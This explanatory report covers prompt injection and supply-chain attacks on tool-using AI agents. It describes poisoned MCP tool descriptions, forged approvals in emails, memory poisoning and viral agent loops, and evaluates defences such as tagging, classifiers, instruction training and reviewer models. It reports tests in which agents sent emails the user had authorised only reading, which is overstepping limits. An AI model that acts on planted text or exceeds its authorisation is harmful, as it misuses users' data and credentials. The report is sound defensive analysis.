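# Prompt injection and runtime supply-chain risk in tool-using AI agents: data sources, tool descriptions and the order of actions

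## How a tool-using agent works and where it can be attacked

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools. The model reads some text, requests an action such as opening a file or sending a message, reads the result, and repeats this until the task is finished. In a prompt injection attack, someone writes text for the model to read, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction. The damage in a plain chatbot is usually a bad answer, but an agent can send emails, change files or pay invoices with the permissions of the person or company it acts for.

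An attacker can target an agent through the material it reads while it works: web pages, documents, messages, stored memories and tool descriptions. This requires no flaw in the program's code and no access to the machine it runs on. The material forms a runtime supply chain, separate from the libraries and other code that developers select when they build the program.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and most agents run some version of it. The program around the model, called the harness, builds a prompt from its own instructions, the definitions of the available tools and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool name and arguments. If it returns a tool call, the harness executes it,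 appends the output to the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the model. The loop repeats until the model returns a final answer, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of calls.

The context is the text that the model reads before each step, and it mostly grows. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one so that the server can reuse earlier computation. A sentence added at the second step is therefore still there at the twentieth. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version that preserves the gist, which may include that sentence.

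The example from here on is an office assistant with four tools: `read_file` opens documents on the company drive, `fetch_url` retrieves a web page, `summarize` condenses text, and `send_email` sends a message from the employee's account. An employee in human resources asks the assistant to combine the salary spreadsheet with public pay data and send a summary to the department heads.

| Step | Action | Text that enters the context | Who can influence that text |
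|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The harness builds the prompt | Instructions, four tool descriptions, the request | The developer, the tools' suppliers, the employee |
| 1 | `read_file` on the spreadsheet | Names and salaries | Anyone who can edit the spreadsheet |
| 2 | `fetch_url` on a pay survey | The page's text, including any that a human visitor would not see | The site's owner and anyone who can post there |
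| 3 | `summarize` on both | A short comparison | The tool's supplier, and everyone who influenced steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 | `send_email` to the department heads | A confirmation or an error message | The mail service |

The execution path is this whole chain, from the request through the data and the chosen arguments to the message that leaves the building. From step 2 onward, confidential salaries and a stranger's text sit in the same context. The model also writes the recipients' addresses only at step 4, after it has read the stranger's text. In security terms `read_file` and `fetch_url` are sources, places where data enters the agent, and `send_email` is a sink, an action through which data or effects leave it. (`fetch_url` can act as a sink too, since the address in a web request carries information outward.)

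### One stream of text

The Codex harness attaches a role to each item of input. Bolin lists the roles, in decreasing order of priority, as system, developer, user and assistant. In principle, these labels could help keep the model from treating text on a web page as an instruction.

A language model has no separate channels for instructions and data, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 essay for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far. Developers can mark some passages as data, and they can train a model to give those passages less weight. Both measures make an attack less likely to work, but neither gives the sort of guarantee that a database gives.

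Databases once had a similar problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a form field, and a poorly written program pastes it into a query. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's value separately so that the database engine cannot execute the value.

Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, drew this parallel when proposing the name "prompt injection" on September 12, 2022. The day before, Riley Goodside had shown that GPT-3, when asked to translate a passage, would instead obey a contrary instruction inside it. Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble had reported the same weakness to OpenAI in May as "command injection". Willison traced the problem to developers joining their own instructions and the user's text into a single string, and he hoped that model providers would offer separate parameters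 for the two. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the design of language models at the time.

These early cases were direct prompt injection, in which the attacker is the person typing into the system. When a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to posts about remote work, users soon embarrassed the company by getting the bot to repeat its own instructions and threaten the president.

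Indirect prompt injection removes that limit. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, February 2023) introduced the idea. The attacker places instructions in material that the system is likely to retrieve, without interacting with the system directly. The researchers demonstrated this against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications. Some of the routes they list are passive, such as a web page or code repository that a model may later read. Others are active, such as an email to someone whose assistant reads the inbox. A user may also unwittingly copy the instructions from a website and paste them into a chat. Bing Chat's sidebar, which could read whatever page the user had open, picked up instructions that were invisible to the user. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's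 screening model to approve it.

In the office example, the employee who typed the request is the victim. The attacker might be anyone who can edit the pay survey, even someone who has never had an account at the company.

Greshake and colleagues compare processing untrusted retrieved text to executing arbitrary code. The analogy conveys how serious the problem is, but David C argues that it points engineers toward the wrong remedy. Engineers who think of prompt injection as code injection will look for an equivalent of the parameterised query, which may never exist. David C prefers to start from the confused deputy, an older idea in computer security.

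### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. To let a compiler record usage statistics, administrators gave it permission to write files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

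The code was correct when it was written and became dangerous only when the administrators added the licence. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Checking file names would not have solved this, since a user may have good reason to send output to another directory. Hardy instead proposed capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and grant the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would hold a separate one for the statistics file. A user with no right to write to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

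The office assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It holds the employee's rights to read salaries and send mail. The author of the pay survey has neither right, but can try to use both by writing something the model will act on. The assistant would send any resulting message from a genuine account with valid credentials.

The parallel weakens because Tymshare's compiler kept the user's file name and the built-in file name in separate variables, so a programmer could attach different authority to each. A language model combines everything it has read to produce its next output, and nothing inside it records whose instructions a tool-call argument follows. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and to drop the use case if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. If an agent can call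 tools, David C equates the impact with the worst that an attacker with direct access to those tools could do.

### How the Model Context Protocol connects tools

A developer who wrote all four of the office assistant's tools could at least inspect them, but many agents use tools written by other people. These tools are often connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in late 2024. When MCP's maintainers announced the July 28, 2026 version, they reported close to half a billion downloads a month across the main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

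In the official overview from Model Context Protocol (2026), the host is the AI application that the employee uses, and servers are separate programs that offer tools, either on the same machine or over the internet. For each server, the host creates a client, a component that handles the connection. Suppose the company's IT department runs the server for `read_file` and an outside firm runs the one for `fetch_url`.

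The client first sends each server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with each tool's name, a description of what it does and when to use it, and an input schema that defines the arguments it accepts. Whoever runs the server writes this tool metadata. The host merges the metadata from all its servers into one registry and gives the model access to it. The model relies on the descriptions, not a lookup table, to connect a request such as "circulate a summary" to `send_email`.

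Once the model has chosen a tool, the host intercepts the call and sends it to the right server as a `tools/call` request containing the tool's exact name and arguments. The server runs the function and returns a result, usually text, which the host adds to the conversation. The loop then repeats.

A server supplies text to the model when it describes its tools and again when it returns results. The model receives the description before it calls the tool. If the host loads every description at the start, the outside firm's description of `fetch_url` is already in the context when the model fills in the recipients for `send_email`, even if the agent never fetches a page. Tool poisoning means placing instructions to the model in that metadata.

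Servers can also change their tool lists. A client may subscribe to notices of these changes, and typically responds by requesting the new list, which the host then gives to the model. The protocol does not guarantee that every notice arrives, so the overview recommends polling as well. Bolin notes that the list can change in the middle of a conversation, and worries mainly about having to recompute the prompt. Such changes also create a security risk called a rug pull, in which a supplier alters a tool after someone has approved it.

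The protocol itself does little to control any of this. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the specification, describes tools as "model-controlled" and recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call. It does require clients to treat annotations, the optional notes on how a tool behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Tool names need only be unique within one server, so two suppliers can each offer a tool called `search`, and the host has to tell them apart.

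This leaves policy to the host. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security, also place enforcement in the host, and report that human approval is the primary and often the only defence. They add that many implementations keep context, metadata and executable instructions together without strong isolation. A host's protection may not cover every tool. The Codex sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself provides, and Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

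The July 2026 version removed the opening handshake and the sessions that earlier accounts describe, including that of Gaire and colleagues. Each request is now independent. A server that needs to keep track of something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping cart, returns an identifier, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. The specification warns that for servers with logins such an identifier is "a name, not a capability", the distinction Hardy drew nearly forty years ago, and that the server should check the caller's rights every time.

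### A supply chain that forms while the agent runs

Developers of ordinary software declare the libraries they need and fetch them when they build or deploy the program, and they can check signatures and scan for known flaws before anyone uses it. *SoK*, a survey by Yang, Yang and colleagues (February 2026), contrasts this static supply chain with the one an agent assembles as it works. An agent depends on documents, data, outside services and tools that it chooses while it runs, according to what seems relevant to the task, so nobody can list them in advance. For example, the pay survey that the office assistant reads in step 2 may not have existed when the developer shipped the assistant.

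Static suppliers are not always trustworthy either. Gaire and colleagues note that the public package registries npm and PyPI suffered so much abuse that their operators had to introduce stronger signing and publisher checks. But a team can freeze a library at one version and test it before release, which it cannot do with a web page that the agent chooses at runtime.

The two chains also differ in shape. Static dependencies run one way, from supplier to product, whereas an agent can write to the sources it reads, so its output can come back as input to itself or to another agent. Yang and colleagues call the harmful version a viral agent loop. One agent reads hostile text and copies it into a message or wiki page, which a second agent later retrieves. Suppose the assistant's summary carries over a hostile line from the pay survey, and the department heads have assistants that read their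 mail. Those assistants then receive the line in a message from a trusted colleague. Yang and colleagues cite Morris II, a research demonstration in which an email agent passed on such text using its normal permission to send mail. An agent that saves notes can also pass hostile text to its own later sessions, which is one form of memory poisoning.

The attacker in this framework plants material in wikis, forums, code repositories or tool registries and waits for an agent to pick it up, never altering the model, its instructions or the computers that host it. Yang and colleagues call this attacker a "man-in-the-environment", by contrast with the man-in-the-middle, who tampers with a connection. Encryption doesn't prevent the attack, because the agent fetches the page it asked for from the real site over a secure connection.

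For tools, the survey divides the agent's work into phases, each open to a different sort of attack:

- **Discovery** turns an intention into the name of a tool. An attacker can write a description that matches common requests better than the honest tool's does. Models also invent plausible names for software packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register those names first.
- **Implementation** turns the name into running code. Here the agent has chosen the right tool, but the code has a hidden backdoor, or installing it pulls in a hostile package.
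- **Invocation** runs the code with particular arguments and particular authority.

Yang and colleagues write the last phase as Invoke(*T*, *θ*, *C*) → (*o*, Δ). For the assistant's final step, *T* is `send_email`, *θ* is the recipients and the text, *C* is the employee's mail credentials, *o* is the returned confirmation, and Δ is the new message in the recipients' inboxes. An attacker who can influence *θ* does not need the other phases. The salaries go to the wrong address even though the tool is genuine, its code is sound and the credentials are valid. Allowlists and signed packages protect discovery and implementation, but Yang and colleagues concede that these defenses do not detect this case.

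### Attack success rate

Research on these attacks usually reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that reached the attacker's goal:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

Tests differ in what they count as a successful attack, so their success rates cannot be compared without knowing each definition. Yang and colleagues cite a rate of 98% for images and sounds that steer a model's output, and 70% for planted documents that target particular questions. Neither figure measures the chance that an agent will send an email it should not. In a test of the office assistant, "success" might mean that the model mentioned the planted instruction, drafted a message to the attacker, or sent a message containing salaries. The same run could yield a quite different rate under each definition.

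A low attack success rate can also be misleading if the attacker gets many tries, which is easy when each try only takes an edit to a web page. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

### What a check on the user's prompt misses

Suppose the company installs a filter that checks every request its employees type. The filter correctly allows the request about salaries, which is legitimate, but that request is only one item in the first row of the table above. The filter does not check the tool descriptions, the spreadsheet, the pay survey, the summary, the mail service's reply or the arguments of any tool call. Greshake and colleagues noticed this gap in 2023, when some systems filtered what users typed but not what the model retrieved.

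Running the filter over everything that enters the context catches some attacks, but David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an instruction. Yang and colleagues see a similar weakness in using a second model as the judge, since it has to read the same hostile text and can be manipulated by it too. They still want such a judge, alongside firmer limits on what the agent can do.

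Even a filter that interpreted every sentence correctly could not determine whether the email at step 4 may be sent. That depends on where the email's contents came from and whom the employee meant to receive them, which the wording of a web page cannot establish. David C advises putting more of the effort into deterministic safeguards, which are ordinary code that limits what the system can do. For the office assistant, this code would have to check whether a message containing salary data may go to the address in the call, regardless of what text led the model to write that address.

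## Listing what an agent reads, what it can do and whom it trusts

Before deploying the assistant, the company needs to list how data enters it, which tools can send data out and who controls each of them. Without this inventory, the company can't write a rule about where salary data may go. It can list the channels through which text arrives and who can write to each one, even though nobody can list in advance every web page the assistant will read. For example, "any public web page, written by anyone" is a usable entry.

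### The inventory

For each input, the inventory records who can write to it. Companies tend to track who can read a file, because confidentiality rules cover that, but an attacker needs write access to plant text. The inventory also records who supplies each tool and who can change it later. For each credential (a password, key or token that lets the agent use a service), it should list everything the credential gives access to, including what the task doesn't need. For each sink, the company notes whether anyone can undo the effect.

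Suppose that in the office example the IT department also runs the server for `send_email`, and the outside firm behind `fetch_url` also runs `summarize`.

| Kind of entry | Entry | What the company records |
|---|---|---|
| Input: who can write to it? | The request | The employee, and the author of any text pasted into it |
| | Salary spreadsheet | Everyone with edit rights to its folder |
| | Pay survey | The site's owner and anyone who can post there |
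| | Tool descriptions | The IT department for two, the outside firm for two |
| | Tool results | Whoever runs the tool, and whoever wrote the material it processed |
| Tool: who supplies it, and who can change it? | `read_file`, `send_email` | The IT department; its server administrators |
| | `fetch_url`, `summarize` | The outside firm, which can change either at any time |
| Credential: what does it open? | Drive login | Every file the employee can open |
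| | Mail login | Sending to any address in the employee's name |
| Sink: can anyone undo its effect? | `send_email` | No, once a message has left the company |
| | `fetch_url` | No; the site receives whatever the web address contains |
| | `summarize` | No; the firm receives the full text |

`summarize`, in the last row, runs on the outside firm's server, so a normal run gives that firm the whole salary list even without an attacker. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), security guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), recommends local servers for private data. The IT department could run its own copy of `summarize`, and the example from here on assumes that it does.

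The drive login is also far too broad. The task needs one spreadsheet, but a human resources employee's login may also open contracts and disciplinary files. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives a similar example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings, not just those of the user making the request.

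The six agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They want a person to approve actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

### The lethal trifecta

Once the company has filled in the inventory, it can apply two quick tests. The first, from Willison (2025), *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is whether an agent combines three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker who can get text in front of such an agent can tell it to fetch the private data and send it to them. If any of the three is missing, this kind of theft fails.

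The office assistant has all three, because it reads salaries, reads a stranger's web page and sends email. A reviewer who looked at one tool at a time could easily miss this, because `read_file` cannot send anything and `send_email` cannot open the spreadsheet. Willison argues that MCP makes the problem worse by encouraging people to mix tools from different suppliers. A single server can also combine all three. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private material.

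Removing `send_email` would not be enough, because `fetch_url` is also a sink that can send data out. Willison counts any tool as a sink if it can make a web request, load an image or even show the user a link to click. Vendors fixed almost all of the cases in their products that Willison had collected, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. A company that assembles its own tools has to block these routes itself.

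The trifecta covers only the theft of data. If the IT department blocked every route out of the company but added a `write_file` tool, a line hidden in the pay survey could lead the assistant to change figures in the salary spreadsheet, and payroll might pay the new amounts. The assistant would still pass the trifecta test, because nothing leaves the company. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has broad write access. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. It does both, and the company loses the logs even though no data leaks.

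### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers this sort of damage. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

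"Change state" includes deleting a file or altering a salary, so the assistant with `write_file` has all three properties even when it cannot send anything outside. The original assistant also has all three. Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three in one session should not run autonomously and needs supervision, such as human approval, or another reliable check.

The company can instead remove one property, though this would make the assistant somewhat less useful. To remove [A], it could take away `fetch_url` and have the assistant use pay data that human resources has bought and checked. The comparison would cover fewer employers and might be months old. The company would also have to limit who can edit the spreadsheet, or untrusted text could still come in that way.

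Removing [B] means denying the assistant access to the salaries. It could still research public pay and email a summary, but the employee would have to do most of the job, adding the company's own figures, by hand.

For this task, [C] is probably the easiest to restrict. The assistant writes a draft, and the employee checks the text and the recipients before sending it. This takes a few minutes and protects only if the employee actually reads the draft. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and that approval suits background processes poorly. A report that goes out automatically every night would need a different design. `fetch_url` also needs a limit. Meta gives the example of a travel assistant that may visit addresses returned by trusted sources but not ones it has constructed itself.

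Meta also allows an agent to switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. For example, an agent could browse the internet without access to private data, then make a one-way switch that opens internal systems and turns communication off. The office assistant would fetch the pay survey first, lose both `fetch_url` and `send_email`, and only then open the spreadsheet. The stranger's text would still be in the context, but the assistant would have no tool for sending the salaries. The original run doesn't fit this pattern because the assistant opens the spreadsheet before it fetches the survey.

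An agent with only two of the properties can still be unsafe, although Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a summary of Meta's post, describes a diagram that labels every pair "Safe". For example, an agent that reads public web pages and edits a folder of document templates that nobody regards as sensitive has only [A] and [C]. A hostile page could still lead it to put a fraudster's bank details into the invoice template. The company using the agent would avoid this mistake by counting anything as sensitive if a wrong change to it would be expensive.

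Meta says the rule supplements least privilege (giving each component only the access it needs) and does not replace it. The rule also does not cover what Meta considers less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer. If the pay survey misleads the assistant into reporting that salaries are already above the market, the department heads may make a bad decision even though the assistant passes both tests.

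### What official and professional guidance recommends

The NSA tells organisations to keep an inventory of every deployed MCP agent and tool, with versions, patch history and known security concerns. This helps a security team respond quickly when someone discloses a flaw, but it would not show that, say, forty people can edit the salary spreadsheet. The NSA's advice on trust zones comes closer to addressing that problem. It suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, and keeping tools for public data, such as weather, apart from those for health or financial records. A company that followed this strictly would split the office assistant into two agents, one for the web and one for salaries.

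The six agencies ask for more lists: a registry of third-party components, an allow list of approved tools and versions, and a registry of agents that operators periodically compare with the agents running. They also say organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this advice rules out the salary report, which Meta would permit with human approval. But the agencies don't say how much risk or sensitivity is too much, and in the same document they recommend human approval for high-stakes actions by agents. An organisation could cite the document to forbid the office assistant or to allow it with safeguards.

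OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. OWASP (2025) describes it as the work of more than 100 experts and a starting point for reducing risk. The fourth entry, ASI04, is about agentic supply chains. *Attacking & Threat Modeling The Agentic Top Ten* (Cox, 2026) describes it as covering agents, tools and related artefacts from third parties that may be "malicious, compromised, or tampered with in transit". These include models, datasets, plug-ins, other agents, registries and update channels, whether developers fixed them in advance or the agent loads them while running. *Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities*, a lesson from the security vendor Snyk, adds prompt templates and tool definitions. These lists of components are useful for finding suppliers that an inventory has missed, but they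 help less with the salary spreadsheet because it comes from colleagues, not a third party.

The guidance also differs over what went wrong in the GitHub case. In the launch announcement for the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) use it as their example of a supply-chain vulnerability. The NSA blames permissions, because users gave the tools blanket access to public and private repositories. Willison points to the combination of capabilities. These explanations are compatible, and each corresponds to an item in the inventory: who supplies the server, what its credential gives access to, and who can write to the issues it reads.

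OWASP has a separate Top 10 for MCP, still in beta, which includes permissions that expand over time, tampered dependencies and context shared too widely between tasks or users. It defines tool poisoning more broadly than most research does, including a tool's outputs as well as the tool itself. Two security reviewers may therefore both report checking for tool poisoning when only one examined what the tools return.

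The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has mostly played a supporting role in this guidance. Apostol Vassilev of NIST sat on the review board for OWASP's agentic list, and the six agencies refer readers to NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* and its Secure Software Development Framework. Both are general security documents, and neither covers what a company should record about an agent's inputs.

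Cox thinks allow lists, documented permissions and human review are either impossible for agents at scale or, if an organisation enforces them properly, leave an ordinary software workflow with no autonomy. This is a serious objection for an agent that chooses its own tools from public registries while it runs. It matters less for an assistant with four tools, because the list is short and the company may be happy with something close to an ordinary workflow.

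### Entries that inventories often miss

The description of a tool such as `fetch_url` is also an input, so it needs its own entry naming whoever can edit it. A company may forget this when it lists the tool. A description's wording can influence an agent even if it contains no hidden instructions. The six agencies warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and recommend a standard format that avoids such language.

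Shared folders cause trouble because people assume that internal material is trustworthy. Listing a spreadsheet's source as "the company drive" does not show who can write to it. Contractors, former project members and an automated process that copies in text from a web form may all have access. An inbox is more exposed, since anyone who knows the address can put text into it.

Adding a tool after the review can invalidate the earlier results, because both tests depend on the whole set of tools. The NSA describes an experiment in which researchers connected a malicious MCP server to a client that was also using a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server's tool descriptions caused the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages. An inventory entry for the WhatsApp server could have been accurate before and after the attack. The company therefore needs to repeat both tests whenever it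 adds a tool, a supplier changes one, or someone widens a credential's permissions or a folder's edit rights.

Whole agents can also be missing from the inventory. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that 82% of enterprises in a Cloud Security Alliance survey had AI agents in their systems that they did not know about. Token Security, a security company, commissioned the survey, so the figure deserves some caution. OWASP's MCP list includes "shadow" servers, which developers or researchers set up for an experiment, often with default passwords, and never report. The NSA recommends scanning the network for these servers regularly and comparing each scan with the last, since a server may move to a different port.

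## Handling untrusted documents, messages and memory

An inventory shows the company which inputs a stranger can write to, but the agent still has to read many of them. The office assistant can't compare salaries with the market unless it opens the pay survey. Developers try to reduce the risk by marking untrusted text, scanning it, training the model to discount instructions in it, or having a second model review the agent's proposed actions. These defences stop many crude attacks but are much less effective against attacks that resemble ordinary business correspondence. An agent with long-term memory may also act on such text weeks after reading it.

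### How text changes an action

A hostile document may change which tool the agent calls next. After reading the pay survey, the office assistant might open a folder of contracts that the employee never mentioned. Anyone who checked the log would see a call that doesn't fit the request.

A document can also change a single argument, such as the recipients of the salary email, without changing the sequence of calls. An email can supply new bank details for an invoice that an agent was going to pay anyway. A comment in source code can lead a coding agent to install a package with a slightly different name, and an error message from a tool can suggest another address for the next attempt. A log that records only tool names would look normal in all these cases.

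An attack can rely on a false claim instead of an explicit command. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, describe an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. An honest email would contain the same sentence, so the agent must check whether the approval exists. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble this kind of social engineering rather than a plain command to ignore earlier instructions.

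### Marking data as data

The easiest defence to add is to wrap untrusted text in tags and tell the model that nothing between the tags is an instruction. Microsoft researchers published a version of this defence, called spotlighting, in 2024.

How well tags and a strict reminder work depends heavily on the model, and results from one model may not hold for another, even from the same company. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) gave assistants documents written to make them save a false memory about the user. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on GPT-5.5 in 99.8% of attempts to plant a preference or belief. Tags and a strict reminder cut this to 4.6%, and to zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But on GPT-5.4 the rate fell only from 99.4% to 69.6%, and it rose again to 84.0% when the researchers let the attack adapt to the defence.

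Careful wording of the system prompt can also fail against adapted attacks. On Kimi K2.6, an instruction that the researchers refined by automated search held the attack's success rate to 6.2%, but an adapted attack succeeded 64.6% of the time.

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes how a healthcare technology company marks trusted and untrusted input to nine agents in daily use. The harness puts the sender's identity, the channel and the time into a separate block that users cannot write to, and labels display names, forwarded messages and tool output as untrusted. An outsider therefore gains nothing by copying the owner's display name, provided the model relies on the block. Maiti calls this the most brittle of the company's four layers of defence, because it works only if the model follows instructions about how to interpret its input.

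The harness also needs a rule for which text to mark. If it marks web pages but treats the company drive as trusted, it will leave the salary spreadsheet unmarked, no matter who has edited it.

### Classifiers that scan incoming text

A classifier is a separate model, usually a small one, that reads text and scores how closely it resembles an attack. The harness blocks any text that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless documents, so researchers often report a measure that does not depend on the threshold, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text, counting ties as half. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

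Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of emails to test whether classifiers can recognise a false claim of authority. The emails in each pair share the same professional text except for one clause. In one version, the clause claims that the recipient's assistant already has permission to reply, for example under a company policy. In the other, it makes a neutral remark, such as that an automated reply would be fine. Meta's classifiers Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is chance.

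The researchers deliberately made the test hard by excluding the vocabulary that such classifiers learn to detect. But retraining on these emails would not solve the problem, because whether a claim of permission is false depends on what the user authorised, which the email doesn't show. A classifier that reads only the email could at best flag every mention of an approval, including the genuine ones.

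Scanners do better when the hostile text has a recognisable form. The best scanner Pulipaka and colleagues tried, a language model that searches documents for passages aimed at the assistant's memory, scored above 0.96 at locating them. All of those passages came from reusable templates. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested four filters on a wider range of memory attacks. The best overall, PromptArmor, detected 84% of attacks that contained explicit commands or other visible patterns, but only 42.5% of those that read like ordinary facts or records. Another, DataFilter, caught 23% of all attacks and flagged 53% of harmless inputs.

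When attacks are rare, most of a filter's alarms can be false even if it flags few harmless inputs. PromptArmor caught 67.67% of all attacks and flagged 1% of harmless inputs. If one document in a thousand is hostile, a filter with those rates would catch about 68 of the 100 hostile documents in a set of 100,000 and raise 999 false alarms, so roughly 94% of its alarms would be false. If each alarm blocks a document, employees lose work. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark, AgentDojo, in which a detector's false alarms cut the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

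### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train the agent's own model to prioritize instructions by source. OpenAI researchers proposed such an instruction hierarchy in 2024, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank anything that arrives through a tool. Training uses examples in which these conflict to teach the model to follow the higher-ranking source.

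Meta SecAlign uses a related method. Its developers further trained LLaMA-3.3-70B with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. In each pair, the preferred answer ignores an instruction planted in the data, and the other follows it.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave both models their paired emails and a tool for sending replies. The user had authorised replies in half the tests. In the rest, the user had asked only for something like a summary, so the assistant should not have sent any email. The percentages are the share of cases in which the model sent one.

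| What the user authorised | Version of the email | LLaMA-3.3-70B | SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Reading only | Claims authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Replying | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Replying | Claims authority | 97.7% | 99.8% |

SecAlign did much worse than the model it came from when the user had authorised only reading. The false claim added only three or four percentage points for each model. Both models mostly ignored the limits of the user's request, with or without the false claim. The system prompt may have encouraged this by telling the assistant to send emails directly when appropriate, without drafting them or asking first.

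The SecAlign result shows that a model can resist familiar injections and still exceed what its user allowed. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign's training suppressed reactions to typical injection phrases, or that it assumed a simpler setting in which an agent should never act on outside content. They tested neither explanation. The result concerns one safety-trained model and doesn't show that instruction training generally makes agents less careful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an email in only 0.67% of a sample of the same scenarios.

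A second test, using 4,300 injections that people had written for a public attack competition, found another drawback. The researchers told both models to summarise the emails and flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent anything. LLaMA flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign 54.6%, so a security team that relied on these warnings would lose about two-fifths of them by switching to SecAlign, the safety-trained model.

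### A second model as reviewer

A reviewing model can check each proposed action before the harness executes it. For the office assistant, the reviewing model might receive the employee's request and the proposed `send_email` call, then assess whether the call serves the request. The main design question is what else the reviewing model should read.

A reviewer that reads the same documents as the agent can be fooled by the same text. In one of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly identified a claim of authority in an email as a prompt injection. They then had an attacking model revise the email until it contained a forged earlier message from the user, and the same Claude model described the permission as something the user had explicitly stated. A reviewer that read the thread would see the same forged message.

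Choosing a reviewer from another vendor gives only partial protection. The most effective emails written to attack Claude Sonnet 4.6 also worked, unchanged, on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

A reviewer that sees only the request and the proposed call is harder to manipulate, although hostile text can still reach it through the arguments, such as the body of an email. It could notice an outside address among the recipients, but not whether a new bank account on an invoice is correct, because the evidence is in documents it hasn't read. Bhowmik's experiment shows how badly a model can judge without context. A filter decided whether to trust each stored memory without seeing the user's question or the conversation the memory came from. An audit of 50 discarded memories found that the content gave a reason to discard only two of them.

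A reviewer that can take actions is also a target. Maiti's company runs an agent that audits the others and can log in to all nine machines, and Maiti describes this agent as the highest-value target in the fleet. The company limits the agent's permissions and keeps a log of its actions that the agent can't alter. A model that only reviews tool calls doesn't need any tools, because it can return a yes or no to the harness. The harness should still apply its own fixed rules when the answer is yes.

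### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think much of this work wrongly assumes that an attack is an instruction hidden in data and that the defence is to separate instructions from data. Agents often have good reason to act on what a document says. If a defence blocks all influence from outside text, the agent will ignore genuine approvals as well as forged ones.

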